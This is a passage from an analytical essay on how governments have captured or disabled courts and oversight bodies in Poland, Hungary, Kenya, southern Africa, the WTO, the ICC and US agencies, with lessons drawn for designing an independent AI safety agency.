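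On October 30 a group of the new judges entered the building. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended the president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and his deputy for 30 days for obstructing the tribunal's work. She took charge under a rule that lets the judge with the longest judicial experience stand in for an absent leader. Riot police kept Święczkowski out, but Nawrocki got in and physically clashed with Korwin-Piotrowska, according to Notes From Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026).

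Four days later eight judges held a general assembly. The rules require two-thirds of the judges, normally ten of fifteen, but the assembly decided that eight was enough. The quorum was again in dispute, and this time the judges aligned with the government fell short of it. Święczkowski and Nawrocki called the takeover a coup. In interviews for Rzeczpospolita's *„Prawo nie zna takiej konstrukcji”. Prawnicy o odsunięciu prezesa Trybunału Konstytucyjnego* (2026), Jerzy Stępień, a former president of the tribunal, saw a possible legal basis for the suspension, while the law professor Jacek Zaleśny saw none.

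Korwin-Piotrowska argues that the old leadership had let the tribunal stop doing its job. In Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych. Korwin-Piotrowska* (2026), she says that it had not decided a single citizen's constitutional complaint all year. If so, the tribunal was no longer doing much for the people it was meant to protect, but that doesn't settle who may lead it.

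On November 18 three chambers of the Supreme Court resolved that the tribunal's rulings apply even if unpublished, according to Teraz.sk's *V Poľsku platia rozsudky Ústavného súdu aj bez zverejnenia* (2026). The Supreme Court's judges had taken a similar position in 2016, when that position hurt the other political side. The new resolution may carry less weight, because both European courts have found that one of the three chambers is not a properly established court. Poland now also lacks agreement on which judges could settle the dispute over the tribunal.

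### Hungary since April 2026

Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of 199 seats on April 12. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, points out that the result nearly mirrors the previous election. Tisza won 70 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote, the same vote share that gave Fidesz about 68 percent of the seats in 2022. Tisza therefore had the same power over the constitution that Fidesz had used.

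On July 13 parliament passed a broad amendment. *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, lists the changes to the Constitutional Court. The judges can again fully review budget and tax laws and elect their own president. Their terms return to nine years, and they must retire at 70. The age limit removed four of the fifteen judges, including the Court's president, Péter Polt. The amendment also ended the term of Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok. In August parliament replaced him with Baka, who had lost his post as Supreme Court president in 2011.

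In September parliament elected five judges to the court by 137 votes to 6, while Fidesz and its allies protested by refusing to vote (Molnár 2026, *Alkotmánybíróvá választották a Tisza öt jelöltjét*). Tisza's majority had elected another judge in July, so it had chosen six of the court's fifteen. One of the six, Miklós Ligeti, had earlier called the court captured.

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) criticized the plan in June for removing the two presidents without due process. The public had five days to comment. The group compared the age limit to Fidesz's 2011 lowering of the limit for ordinary judges. The comparison is fair, since Magyar had said publicly that he wanted Polt gone. But Human Rights Watch also notes a difference: Fidesz had removed the Court's age limit of 70 in 2013, which kept five of its preferred judges in office. In *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* (2026),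 McCarthy objects from the right that forcing judges out went further than the EU had asked.

The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises European governments, is due to adopt its opinion on Sulyok's removal at its session of December 11–12, according to *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026). That is nearly six months after Sulyok asked for the opinion and four months after his successor's election.

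### Can a captured body be repaired within the rules?

Rules that protect judges from a hostile government, such as fixed terms, also protect judges whom a hostile government has installed. The captured body may even control the procedure for repairing it. Hungary's constitution already allowed parliament to impeach Sulyok, but the Constitutional Court would have conducted the case. Poland's reform laws went to the tribunal they were meant to reform.

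A new government could respect every rule by waiting for its predecessor's appointees to leave the court, but this can take a decade. In the meantime, those judges can strike down the new government's laws, and voters may conclude that elections change nothing.

Hungary's repair was lawful because Tisza had two-thirds of the seats. Poland's coalition had a comparable complaint and stronger support from European judgments, but it lacked the votes, so it resorted to not publishing the court's rulings and to a disputed suspension. The legality of a repair therefore depended on the size of the majority and hardly at all on the damage to the court. A future Fidesz government with two-thirds of the seats could lawfully remove Tisza's judges too.

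A fairer test is whether the repair makes the body better able to stop the government that carries it out. Hungary's amendment passes in one important respect, since Tisza gave the Court back its power over Tisza's own budgets and taxes. The appointments are less reassuring because one party again chose the judges without the opposition. The amendment also abolished the budget veto held by the Budget Council, a small body staffed by Fidesz appointees. Tisza had good reason to fear a veto that could have led to the dissolution of parliament, but it still removed a check on its own government. The first serious test will come when the Court rules against a tax that Tisza wants.

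An AI safety agency could have the same problem if a government friendly to the developers filled it with their allies. For-cause protection, which allows officials to be dismissed only for stated faults, would then keep those allies in place. The founding law could help by naming an outside court that can declare an appointment invalid and suspend the appointee while it decides. The Polish Supreme Court judges got their posts back because a temporary order came within months, whereas the ruling on the tribunal came ten years after the disputed appointments.

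## Kenya's Supreme Court: annulling a president's election and surviving

Kenya's Supreme Court annulled President Uhuru Kenyatta's re-election on September 1, 2017, by four votes to two. Kenyatta threatened the judges and later withheld money and appointments from the courts. But he could not amend the constitution alone, as Hungary's government could, or keep a ruling out of the official gazette, as Poland's could. The new election took place as ordered, and the Court ruled against him again in 2022.

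The Court grew out of an earlier disputed election. In December 2007 the opposition leader, Raila Odinga, would not take his complaint to judges he thought the president controlled, and the violence that followed killed more than 1,000 people. The constitution of 2010 created a Supreme Court of seven judges and made it the only court that can hear a challenge to a presidential election, which it must decide within 14 days. Odinga challenged the result in 2013 and lost.

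### A ruling about procedure

In August 2017 the electoral commission announced that Kenyatta had beaten Odinga by 54 percent to 44 (Mutuma 2021, *Kenya's annulled presidential election*). The law required the commission to send each polling station's results electronically to the national counting center and to publish the forms online. Instead, the commission's chairman declared the winner from constituency totals before he had all the forms from the 40,883 polling stations. Four days later the commission admitted that it still lacked authentic forms from 5,015 stations, which covered up to 3.5 million votes, compared with Kenyatta's lead of about 1.4 million.

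The commission blamed poor phone coverage. In its full reasons for *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017*, the majority of the Supreme Court of Kenya answered that officials could have driven to a place with a signal within a few hours.

The commission also resisted inspection. On August 28 the Court ordered it to give the parties read-only access to its servers. Two Court-appointed experts reported that the commission handed over activity logs on a hard disk and refused to say where they came from. It gave partial access on the last afternoon of the hearing, too late to be of use. The judges held this refusal against the commission and said they had to accept that either someone had broken into the system, officials had interfered with the data, or the commission had bungled the transmission and could not verify its own figures.

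The main legal dispute concerned section 83 of the Elections Act. It protects an election from annulment if the election followed the principles of the constitution and the election laws, "or" if the breach did not affect the result. Kenyatta's lawyers said a challenger therefore had to prove both a breach of principle and an effect on the result. The majority relied heavily on the word "or" and held that either was enough, provided the breach was substantial. Read literally, the section favors Kenyatta's side, since an election that passes either test is safe. A better argument for the majority's reading is that the constitution requires elections to be transparent and verifiable, and courts should interpret the statute to fit the constitution.

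Even so, a ruling about procedure was easier to defend than one about who had won. The judges called the size of Kenyatta's vote irrelevant and found no misconduct by him. To declare Odinga the winner, they would have needed proof about millions of votes within two weeks, and would have been choosing the president themselves. Much of their evidence came from the electoral commission's admissions and its failure to obey court orders. They said they would rule the same way if the faults recurred, whoever the candidates were.

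The remedy also gave Kenyatta less to gain by attacking the Court because, as in the earlier model of retaliation, the block was short. The Court ordered a new election within 60 days, and he had reason to expect to win it.

Two judges dissented. One of them, Njoki Ndung'u, argued that party agents had agreed the counts at the polling stations and that nobody had disproved them, so a fault in sending the results should not cancel millions of votes (Supreme Court of Kenya's *Odinga & another v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission & 2 others* (2017)). The objection is serious, because a court that rules on procedure can annul a correct result. The majority answered that nobody could check whether this result was correct, and that the commission held the evidence and would not produce it.

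An AI safety agency could similarly block a release because the developer withheld test records or refused to give outside evaluators access, without first proving that the model is dangerous. Its founding law would need to say that such a refusal counts against the developer. But the developer can end such a block by complying, and the agency must then judge the danger itself, because a model with complete records can still be dangerous.

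### Threats, money and appointments

The day after the ruling, Kenyatta said "We shall revisit this thing" and asked who had elected the judges (The Express Tribune's *Kenyan president, election overturned by court, attacks judiciary*, 2017). He also called them *wakora*, or crooks. The judges' and magistrates' association condemned his "veiled threats" (Oman Observer's *Kenya judges slam Kenyatta's 'veiled threats' after poll win*, 2017). When the court released its full reasons, Kenyatta called the decision a "judicial coup."

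Chief Justice David Maraga later said in an interview for Nation's *Maraga* that the verbal attacks had shaken many judicial officials. He said he had answered the politicians publicly for the sake of the judges and their families.

Kenyatta's party also tried to narrow the legal grounds for annulment. In October parliament changed section 83 so that courts could annul an election only if a breach had substantially affected the result, but the High Court struck the change down in 2018. Courts can annul an election only if someone challenges it, and the people who bring these challenges also came under pressure. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Final Report* describes intimidating state actions against leading civil society groups just before each of the two deadlines for challenging a presidential result in 2017.

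Other retaliation came later. In August 2018 police arrested the deputy chief justice, Philomena Mwilu, over her dealings with a bank that had since collapsed. The High Court ended the prosecution in May 2019 because investigators had obtained her bank records unlawfully. Many lawyers suspected that the case was revenge for the 2017 ruling, but nobody proved it, and she kept her post. The government and parliament also cut the courts' budget, and in November 2019 Maraga protested publicly that a further cut would stop the mobile courts that serve remote areas. Kenya's constitution protects judges' pay but not the money for running the courts.

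The longest dispute was over new judges. In 2019 the Judicial Service Commission, which selects judges, chose 41 for posts below the Supreme Court. Under the constitution, the president appoints the people the commission recommends, but there is no deadline. Kenyatta refused, citing intelligence reports about some of them, and ignored a High Court order to appoint them. One nominee died while waiting. In June 2021 Kenyatta appointed 34 of the remaining 40. Two of the six he left out, George Odunga and Joel Ngugi, had ruled against his constitutional amendments three weeks earlier. Kenyatta's successor, William Ruto, appointed all six in September 2022.

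Poland's president is now using a similar gap by declining to accept new judges' oaths. A law could close such gaps by making an appointment take effect automatically if the president does not act within, say, 30 days.

### The missing quorum

The new election was due on October 26, 2017. Odinga had withdrawn, saying the commission had not reformed. Three activists asked the Supreme Court to postpone the vote, arguing that conditions in the country made a credible election impossible. The hearing was set for the morning of October 25. The evening before, unknown attackers shot and wounded Mwilu's driver, who was also her bodyguard.

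The Court needs five judges to sit, and only Maraga and Isaac Lenaola came. Maraga said that Mwilu was not in a position to attend, Mohamed Ibrahim was abroad for medical treatment, and Ndung'u had not been able to get a flight back to Nairobi. He said only that Jackton Ojwang and Smokin Wanjala could not come, according to Nation's *Absentee judges clear the way for repeat election*. So the Court never heard the case, and the election went ahead the next day.

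EU observers called the missing quorum "highly unusual" in *EU EOM Statement, 25 October 2017* (2017). The government had declared the day a public holiday at short notice, and opposition senator James Orengo said this was meant to prevent the hearing. Three Court of Appeal judges sat that day despite the holiday and suspended a ruling that had threatened the legality of the election officials' appointments, as Nation's *Quorum hitch, poll officers ruling put Judiciary on the spot* reports. The Star's editorial *Supreme Court has let Kenyans down* (2017) noted that the judiciary could have fetched its missing judges in its own helicopter, and suggested that the Court wanted to avoid a decision.

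That is possible, but the absences don't prove it. Ibrahim was already ill in August, and Mwilu had an obvious reason to stay away. No judge has said publicly that fear was the reason. With Ibrahim abroad, two more absences were enough to stop the hearing, so it could have failed without anyone planning it.

The rough calculation below shows how quickly this risk grows. It uses invented probabilities and treats each available judge as equally likely to miss a hearing, independently of the others.

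| Judges available | Absences that stop the court | Chance of no quorum if each judge is absent 10% of the time | If each is absent 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3% | 35% |
| 6 | 2 | 11% | 58% |
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 83% |

One judge's illness moves the court from the first row of the table to the second, and a threat that frightens every judge a little moves it from the third column to the fourth. Judges who face the same threat probably won't decide independently whether to stay away, which can make a failed hearing even more likely.

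An absent judge also avoids responsibility, since a judge who misses a flight doesn't have to give and sign reasons for refusing to postpone an election. The default rule favored the government, because the election would take place unless the Court stopped it. Similarly, frightening members of an AI safety agency into staying away would help a developer facing an order to withdraw a model, but not one waiting for approval to release it.

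One remedy is to let two or three members issue a temporary order that lapses after perhaps ten days unless the full body confirms it. Substitute members and video hearings would also help. A low quorum for final decisions would be riskier because a small faction could then exercise the body's full power, as the dispute over eight judges in Poland illustrates. These measures won't help if seats stay empty for years, as they have at the World Trade Organization's appeals court.

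### What protected the Court

Kenyatta would have found it hard to do to Kenya's judges what Fidesz did to Hungary's. The constitution fixes the size of the Supreme Court at seven. Parliament can amend it only with the votes of two-thirds of all members in each house, and an amendment that affects the independence of the judiciary also needs a referendum. After the 2017 elections, Kenyatta's party had a majority but not two-thirds.

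He also had limited control over who became or remained a judge. The Judicial Service Commission has eleven members. Judges, magistrates and lawyers elect six, including two from the Law Society of Kenya, the national bar association. The president chooses only the attorney general and two members of the public. Anyone seeking to remove a judge must first persuade the commission that there are grounds, such as gross misconduct or incompetence. The president then appoints a tribunal to investigate, and can dismiss the judge only if the tribunal recommends it. In September 2017 a member of parliament from Kenyatta's party petitioned for Maraga's removal but soon withdrew the petition.

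Lawyers also helped by suing over the blocked appointments, and in early 2018 the Law Society called a boycott of the courts to protest officials' ignoring several High Court orders.

Finally, Kenya's leading politicians were divided, and each could expect to need the Court at some point. Odinga's side had attacked it after 2013 and relied on it in 2017. This division was a less stable protection for the Court than the written rules, because Kenyan alliances change quickly. Kenyatta and Odinga made peace in March 2018, and they were on the same side in the next large case.

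### A durable veto or one brave decision?

Their alliance produced the Building Bridges Initiative, a bill to amend the constitution. It would have created a prime minister, 70 new constituencies and a judiciary ombudsman nominated by the president. Parliament approved it by large majorities in May 2021. Days later, five High Court judges blocked it from going to a referendum, and the Court of Appeal largely agreed with them in August.

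On March 31, 2022, the Supreme Court also ruled against the bill, but on narrower grounds. It held that a president may not start an amendment through the route the constitution reserves for citizens, and that the public had not had a proper say on the new constituencies. It rejected the lower courts' theory that parts of the constitution are beyond ordinary amendment, and held that nobody can bring a civil suit against a sitting president over official acts.

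The case raised the quorum problem again. Resignations had left the electoral commission with three of its seven members, and the lower courts held that it could not validly act. The Supreme Court ruled that three members, the constitutional minimum for such a commission, were enough. Under the lower courts' rule, a few resignations could have kept the commission from organizing a vote.

On one reading, these events show a durable veto. The electoral commission obeyed the 2017 order, and the Court kept its powers and used them against the same president less than five years later. The 2017 judges had faulted the commission for not putting the polling stations' forms online, and in the 2022 election it did so, which let anyone add up the results. The Court then unanimously upheld Ruto's victory over Odinga, whom Kenyatta supported.

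The other reading is that the Court made one strong decision and then held back. It failed to sit on October 25, and on November 20, 2017, it unanimously rejected the petitions against the new election, which Kenyatta had won with 98 percent of the vote after Odinga's boycott. The Carter Center's *Final Report 2017 Kenya General and Presidential Elections* (2018) concluded that political leaders' attacks had seriously undermined the independence of Kenya's institutions. The Building Bridges ruling carried less risk, because Kenyatta was about to leave office, Ruto opposed the bill, and the lower courts had already blocked it. In 2024 the Supreme Court restored one of Ruto's tax laws, which the Court of Appeal had struck down.

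The first reading fits better overall. The November decision may not have come from fear, because the EU observers found that the commission had promptly published full results and forms, and missing forms had been the main fault in August. But nobody can know what the Court would have decided on October 25, and its veto failed that day, when it was needed. The Court has also never annulled a president's election when he was likely to lose the rerun, and the stakes would then be far higher than in 2017.

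The latest attempt to remove judges came from lawyers and other private individuals, although the legal profession had earlier helped to defend the Court. In January 2025 the Judicial Service Commission told all seven Supreme Court judges to answer petitions for their removal. The petitioners included Nelson Havi and Ahmednasir Abdullahi, both former presidents of the Law Society (Gitonga 2026, *Apex court judges challenge petitions seeking their ouster*). Abdullahi had represented Kenyatta in the 2017 case, but he also had a more recent quarrel with the judges. In January 2024 they barred him and his law firm from appearing before them, accusing him of a campaign to ridicule the Court (Nation, *High stakes turf wars that pit Supreme Court judges against the JSC*).

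allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the High Court quashed the commission's notices in October 2026. The court held that the commission must first check whether a complaint discloses a constitutional ground for removal, and then tell each judge exactly what they are accused of. These requirements protect judges from mass complaints by losing parties. But the court also barred any further action based on the same facts, so a valid complaint may never get a hearing. The judges who granted this protection sit below the judges who asked for it, so the public may reasonably question their independence.

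The next presidential election is due in August 2027. Gitonga's *JSC big test as two Supreme Court judges leave* reports that two judges will leave before then, including Ndung'u, who joins the International Criminal Court in March. Without replacements, the seven-member court would have only five judges, the minimum it needs to hear a challenge, so a single absence would stop it from hearing one. The Judicial Service Commission can choose replacements in time, but Ruto, who is expected to run again, must appoint them, and the constitution still gives him no deadline.

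## International tribunals: when the members can switch off the court

International tribunals depend on many governments, unlike Kenya's Supreme Court, which depends on one president to fill its empty seats. The governments that choose and pay a tribunal's judges are often the ones the judges rule against.

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc, dismissed its tribunal's judges after they ruled against Zimbabwe. The United States stopped the World Trade Organization's appeals court by refusing to approve new judges. The International Criminal Court (ICC) is better protected against both methods. The United States, which never joined, has instead attacked its access to banks and software.

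### Southern Africa: letting the judges' terms run out

The tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) opened in Windhoek, Namibia, in 2005. The Summit, the regular meeting of the bloc's presidents and prime ministers, appointed the judges for five years and could reappoint them once. Individuals could sue a government there if they had no remedy at home.

Mike Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer, sued Zimbabwe in the Southern African Development Community (SADC) Tribunal in October 2007 to stop the government from taking his farm under its land reform. A 2005 constitutional amendment had transferred farms like his to the state and barred Zimbabwe's courts from hearing challenges. Seventy-seven other farmers joined the case. While it was pending, attackers abducted and beat Campbell, his wife and his son-in-law and demanded that they drop it.

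On November 28, 2008, the tribunal ruled in *Campbell v. Zimbabwe* that the government had denied the farmers a hearing and owed them compensation. It also found, by four votes to one, that the government had discriminated against them because of their race. It ordered Zimbabwe to leave the remaining farmers on their land and to pay three it had already evicted.

The ruling had legal and political weaknesses. SADC had no charter of rights for the tribunal to apply, so the judges relied on a treaty clause that commits members to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government could reasonably say it had not expected judges to rely so heavily on that clause. The tribunal had also ruled for white landowners in a region where colonial governments had taken land from Black farmers, so the decision probably won it few popular defenders.

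Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and the farm seizures continued. The tribunal could only report this to the Summit, where Zimbabwe has a seat and decisions are made by consensus. The tribunal reported it in 2009 and 2010. Zimbabwe's justice minister replied that the tribunal had never had authority over the country, because too few states had ratified its protocol.

In August 2010 the Summit ordered a review of the tribunal instead of acting against Zimbabwe. It told the judges to take no new cases and did not renew expired terms. The review's consultant concluded that the tribunal was lawful and its rulings binding, but in May 2011 the leaders extended the suspension and decided not to reappoint or replace any judges. They never had to abolish the tribunal, because judges left when their terms ended unless the Summit acted.

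In 2014 the member states adopted a protocol for a new tribunal that would hear only disputes between states. Individuals and companies had brought nearly all of the old tribunal's cases, and governments in the region rarely sue each other. A decade later the protocol still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect.

South Africa's courts gave the farmers some help. In 2013 the Constitutional Court let them enforce the tribunal's award of legal costs against Zimbabwean government property in South Africa. Then, in *Law Society of South Africa v. President* (December 2018), it held that former president Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully and irrationally in helping to suspend the tribunal and in signing the 2014 protocol. Parliament had approved the SADC treaty, which gave South Africans access to the tribunal, and the Court held that a president could not help to take that access away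 by a decision that bypassed the treaty's own amendment procedure. It ordered Zuma's successor, Cyril Ramaphosa, to withdraw the signature, which he did in 2019.

The judgment came eight years after the suspension, too late to save the tribunal, and it bound only one government. Even an order in 2010 might not have saved it. Such an order could have stopped Zuma from agreeing to the suspension, but the judges' terms would still have expired unless every other leader had agreed to renew them.

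### The Appellate Body: one objection at each meeting

World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes begin before a panel, and the losing government can appeal. The Appellate Body, which heard these appeals, had seven members, and three of them had to hear each case. Members served four-year terms and could serve a second term.

The WTO's founders set opposite voting rules for adopting rulings and appointing judges. A ruling becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This ended the loser's power to block a ruling, a power that had weakened the previous trade system. But appointing or reappointing a judge requires consensus, so one government can stop it by objecting at the meeting.

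The United States used that veto sparingly at first. In 2016 President Barack Obama's administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, citing his reasoning in particular cases. From 2017 President Donald Trump's administration blocked the selection of any new members, so seats stayed empty as the existing members' terms expired.

| Date | What happened | Members left |
|---|---|---|
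| June 30, 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández's second term ends | 6 |
| August 1, 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim resigns to join South Korea's government | 5 |
| December 11, 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche's second term ends | 4 |
| September 30, 2018 | Shree Servansing's first term ends, and the US blocks a second | 3 |
| December 10, 2019 | The terms of Ujal Singh Bhatia and Thomas Graham end | 1 |
| November 30, 2020 | Hong Zhao's term ends | 0 |

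The body lost its quorum in December 2019. The US had broken no rule about appointments and had not needed any other government's support.

An empty appeals court gives the losing country its old veto back. A panel's ruling can't become binding while an appeal is pending, and an appeal stays pending as long as nobody can hear it. The US made such an appeal in a steel dispute with India within days of the collapse, and Indonesia did the same in 2022 after the European Union (EU) won a case against its ban on nickel ore exports.

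The US complaints predated Trump, and some were sound. WTO rules limit every appeal to 90 days, but the Appellate Body regularly took longer without asking the parties. It also let its own members finish cases after their terms had ended, under a rule it had written itself. American officials objected that it decided questions it didn't need to answer to resolve disputes, and that it expected panels to follow its earlier rulings as precedent. Above all, they accused it of creating obligations that governments had never accepted, which the treaty forbids, especially by restricting duties on goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices.

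Defenders of the body answered that appeals had become much larger, that traders need consistent rulings, and that the vacancies caused some of the later delays. But the text is clear on the deadline, and the US was right about it.

The United States also had no good way to correct a ruling it thought wrong. Members can adopt an official interpretation of WTO law by a three-quarters vote, but they had never done so and prefer to act by consensus. The US Supreme Court's opponents had a similar problem in 1937 and also targeted the judges.

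In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that accepted many of the US points. It restated the deadline, for example, and declared that rulings are not binding precedent. The US rejected it, arguing that the Appellate Body had ignored these rules before and that members first had to understand why. That was a fair question, but the US did not propose a text it would accept. President Joe Biden's administration continued to block appointments. A proposal to start filling the seats, eventually backed by 130 members, has failed more than eighty times.

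Some trade lawyers, including Pieter Jan Kuijper, argued that the other members could appoint judges by majority vote in an emergency. The members never tried this. A vote might have driven the US out of the organization, and many governments valued their own power to block decisions.

In April 2020, the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a substitute for WTO appeals, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It relies on a WTO rule that lets two parties agree to arbitrate a dispute without anyone else's consent. Participants promise in advance to use it for appeals against each other. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten review the panel's ruling, and their award is binding. The first award, issued in December 2022 within the 90-day limit, concerned Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Europe.

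The substitute restored appeals only for governments willing to accept its rulings. More than fifty WTO members now take part, counting each EU country. The US and India do not, so a government with a complaint against either still risks an appeal that nobody will hear.

### The International Criminal Court: cut off by its suppliers

No single member state can block the election of ICC judges or the court's budget. The 125 member states elect judges by a two-thirds vote, for a single nine-year term, and can pass the budget by two-thirds if they fail to reach consensus. The US is not a member and has no vote.

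The US and the ICC disagree about whether the court needs a country's consent to prosecute its citizens. The ICC claims the power to prosecute crimes committed on a member's territory, even by citizens of a country that never joined. On that basis, it opened an investigation in Afghanistan that could have reached American troops, and in 2024 it issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The US argues that a treaty can't bind a state that rejected it. The court's supporters reply that any country may try foreigners for crimes on its soil and can hand that task to an international court.

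In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the prosecutor, Karim Khan, whom US senators had threatened before he sought the warrant. It then sanctioned judges and deputy prosecutors in several rounds, and added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, in August 2026. By then the sanctions covered nine of the eighteen judges, according to the court's statement *The ICC Strongly Rejects New US Sanctions Designations* (2026), and thirteen current and former officials in all.

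Associated Press' *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa* (2025) describes daily life on the sanctions list. Khan's banks closed his accounts. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, immediately lost her credit cards, and an e-book she had bought vanished from her device. The daughters of the Peruvian judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza can no longer attend work conferences in the US. Quell's *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (2025) reports that, according to court staff, Microsoft canceled Khan's email address. Microsoft later said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

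American companies had little choice but to comply, since anyone who gives material support to a sanctioned person risks fines and prison. The sanctions also worked through companies that US law did not directly bind. A European bank, for example, may close a judge's account because it fears for its American business (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

On October 9, 2026, the US extended the sanctions to the whole court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ..." (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). He expected allies to join in. The measures cut the court off from US dollars, financial services and technology companies, and give American firms six months to stop doing business with it. A court official had said that in early 2025 over 90 percent of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on US companies,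 according to the Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). The US has issued licenses that exempt some dealings for now, but it can withdraw them at any time, and cautious suppliers may leave anyway.

### How the court and its members answered

The ICC had begun to prepare by deciding in late 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. After the October sanctions, it said that it would not be deterred, but that its fate also depended on the states that created it.

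Some ICC officials and partners have challenged the sanctions in American courts. Three judges, including Prost, sued the administration in June 2026, arguing that the sanctions were meant to punish and coerce them (Psaledakis (2026), *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions*). A federal judge, Jesse Furman, has barred the government from sanctioning two US-based human rights groups for working with the court (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*), but his order does not protect the court's bank accounts.

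The EU has a "blocking statute" that could forbid European companies from obeying the sanctions. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urged the European Commission to activate it before the US exemptions expire. James Patrick Sexton, the sanctions researcher interviewed by the Asser Institute, doubts it would work, because most companies would rather pay a European fine than lose access to the American financial system. Amnesty International USA's *EU* (2026) calls for a more practical step, opening an account for the court at the European Central Bank or another public bank.

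On December 7 the members unanimously created a contact group of up to eleven states to seek an end to the sanctions, which take full effect on April 7, 2027. They did not adopt US demands to limit the court's power over political and military leaders, according to Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). The group can't make decisions for the other members, which is a sensible precaution because a few frightened governments could otherwise give up a case to end the sanctions.

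The judges may already have yielded to pressure. On November 12 they ended the part of the Afghanistan investigation that could have involved Americans. ABC News' *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes* (2026) reports that they cited "significant limitations" on the prosecution's ability to investigate and secure evidence but did not elaborate. The timing makes it look as if they held back to avoid retaliation, although Khan had set the same part aside years earlier, also citing problems with evidence, and the prosecutors have appealed. Sanctions can make evidence harder to collect, so the judges' stated reason could be true and still be a result of the pressure.

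### Who could switch off an international check on AI

Governments creating an international agency that could stop the release of a dangerous AI model would have to decide who appoints, renews, pays and supplies its members. These arrangements differed among the three tribunals, and so did the effects of one government's refusal.

| What the body needs | If one government refuses |
|---|---|
| Appointments | At the WTO the seat stays empty; at the ICC the other members can outvote the objector |
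| Renewals | In SADC and the WTO the judge leaves; ICC judges serve one long term and need no renewal |
| Budget | At the WTO one member can hold up the money; at the ICC two-thirds can pass the budget |
| Banking, software and other services | Suppliers in that country must stop serving the ICC, and foreign ones may follow |

Requiring consensus for appointments is risky even when a treaty has few members, because small chances of objection add up. If twenty states must all agree to every appointment and each has a 1 percent chance of objecting, each appointment has an 18 percent chance of failing. If the agency needs two appointments a year, the chance that at least one fails over ten years is 98 percent. These figures are invented and treat objections as independent. The Appellate Body fared worse because one government blocked every seat over a single grievance.

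As in Kenya, who gains when the agency can't act depends on the default rule. If developers need the agency's approval, a state that wants its companies to sell has a reason to help fill the seats, though it may also decide to ignore the agency. If developers don't need approval, a state can protect its companies by blocking appointments, much as governments that lose WTO cases now benefit from its empty appeals court. Blocking appointments would take longer to disable the agency if members could stay until their successors arrived.

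A two-thirds vote removes the single-state veto but may keep the most important states out. Most of the leading AI developers are in the US and China, and either country might refuse to join an agency that could outvote it. An agency without them could still set conditions for selling models in its members' markets. But it would have little control over training or internal use in a country that never joined, and that country could retaliate from outside, as the US has done to the ICC.

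Dependence on suppliers would be an even greater weakness for an AI agency than for a criminal court. Judges can, with some difficulty, go back to paper and a public bank. An agency that tests frontier models needs access to the models and large amounts of computing power, and it might well rent that computing power from the companies whose models it checks. The companies' home government could then stop the tests by ordering them to cut the agency off, without a vote in the agency. The agency would need computers it controls, in a country willing to protect them, before its first dispute, whereas the ICC started replacing its software only after the sanctions had begun.

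## A product-safety commission and the Federal Reserve under the same president

The governments that disabled the Southern African tribunal and the trade appeals court mostly let judges' terms run out. In 2025, President Donald Trump instead dismissed officials in the middle of their terms. In May he removed three of the five members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which sets safety rules for consumer goods and orders recalls. In August he tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

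Both bodies had for-cause protection, but the commission's was worded more strictly. A president could remove its members "for neglect of duty or malfeasance in office but for no other cause", while the Federal Reserve's law just says "for cause". Despite the stricter wording, the three commissioners lost their jobs, while Cook kept her seat at the Federal Reserve.

### The battery vote and the dismissals

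On April 30, 2025, the commission voted 3–2 to propose a safety standard for e-bike and scooter lithium-ion batteries, which can catch fire or explode. The two Republicans, acting chairman Peter Feldman and Douglas Dziak, voted no. According to Arnold & Porter's *Safety Standards Lithium Ion Batteries in Micromobility Products* (2025), they wanted to wait for a bill on the same subject and to send the proposal to the White House's regulatory office first, as a recent executive order required.

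On May 7 one of the Democrats, Richard Trumka, said he would be "a roadblock" to dismissing employees. The next afternoon Feldman asked the members to accept two people from the Department of Government Efficiency, the team then cutting the federal workforce, and gave them until 6 p.m. to answer. All three Democrats refused. That night Trumka and Mary Boyle received emails ending their appointments. Alexander Hoehn-Saric got no email, but Feldman stopped him from working.

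Feldman and Dziak withdrew the battery proposal on May 13, before it was published. The CPSC's *Record of Commission Action* (2025) shows that they received the ballot and finished voting on the same day.

The emails gave no reason for the dismissals. In Diaz (2025), *Trump fires all 3 Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Trumka and Hoehn-Saric blame their refusal to go along with the staff cuts, while the White House says only that the president may fire people in the executive branch. Bicycle Retailer's *Trump sends termination emails to three Democratic CPSC members* (2025) suggests that the battery vote may have added to the conflict. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, senators later asked Feldman to list every outside official he had communicated with about the batteries.

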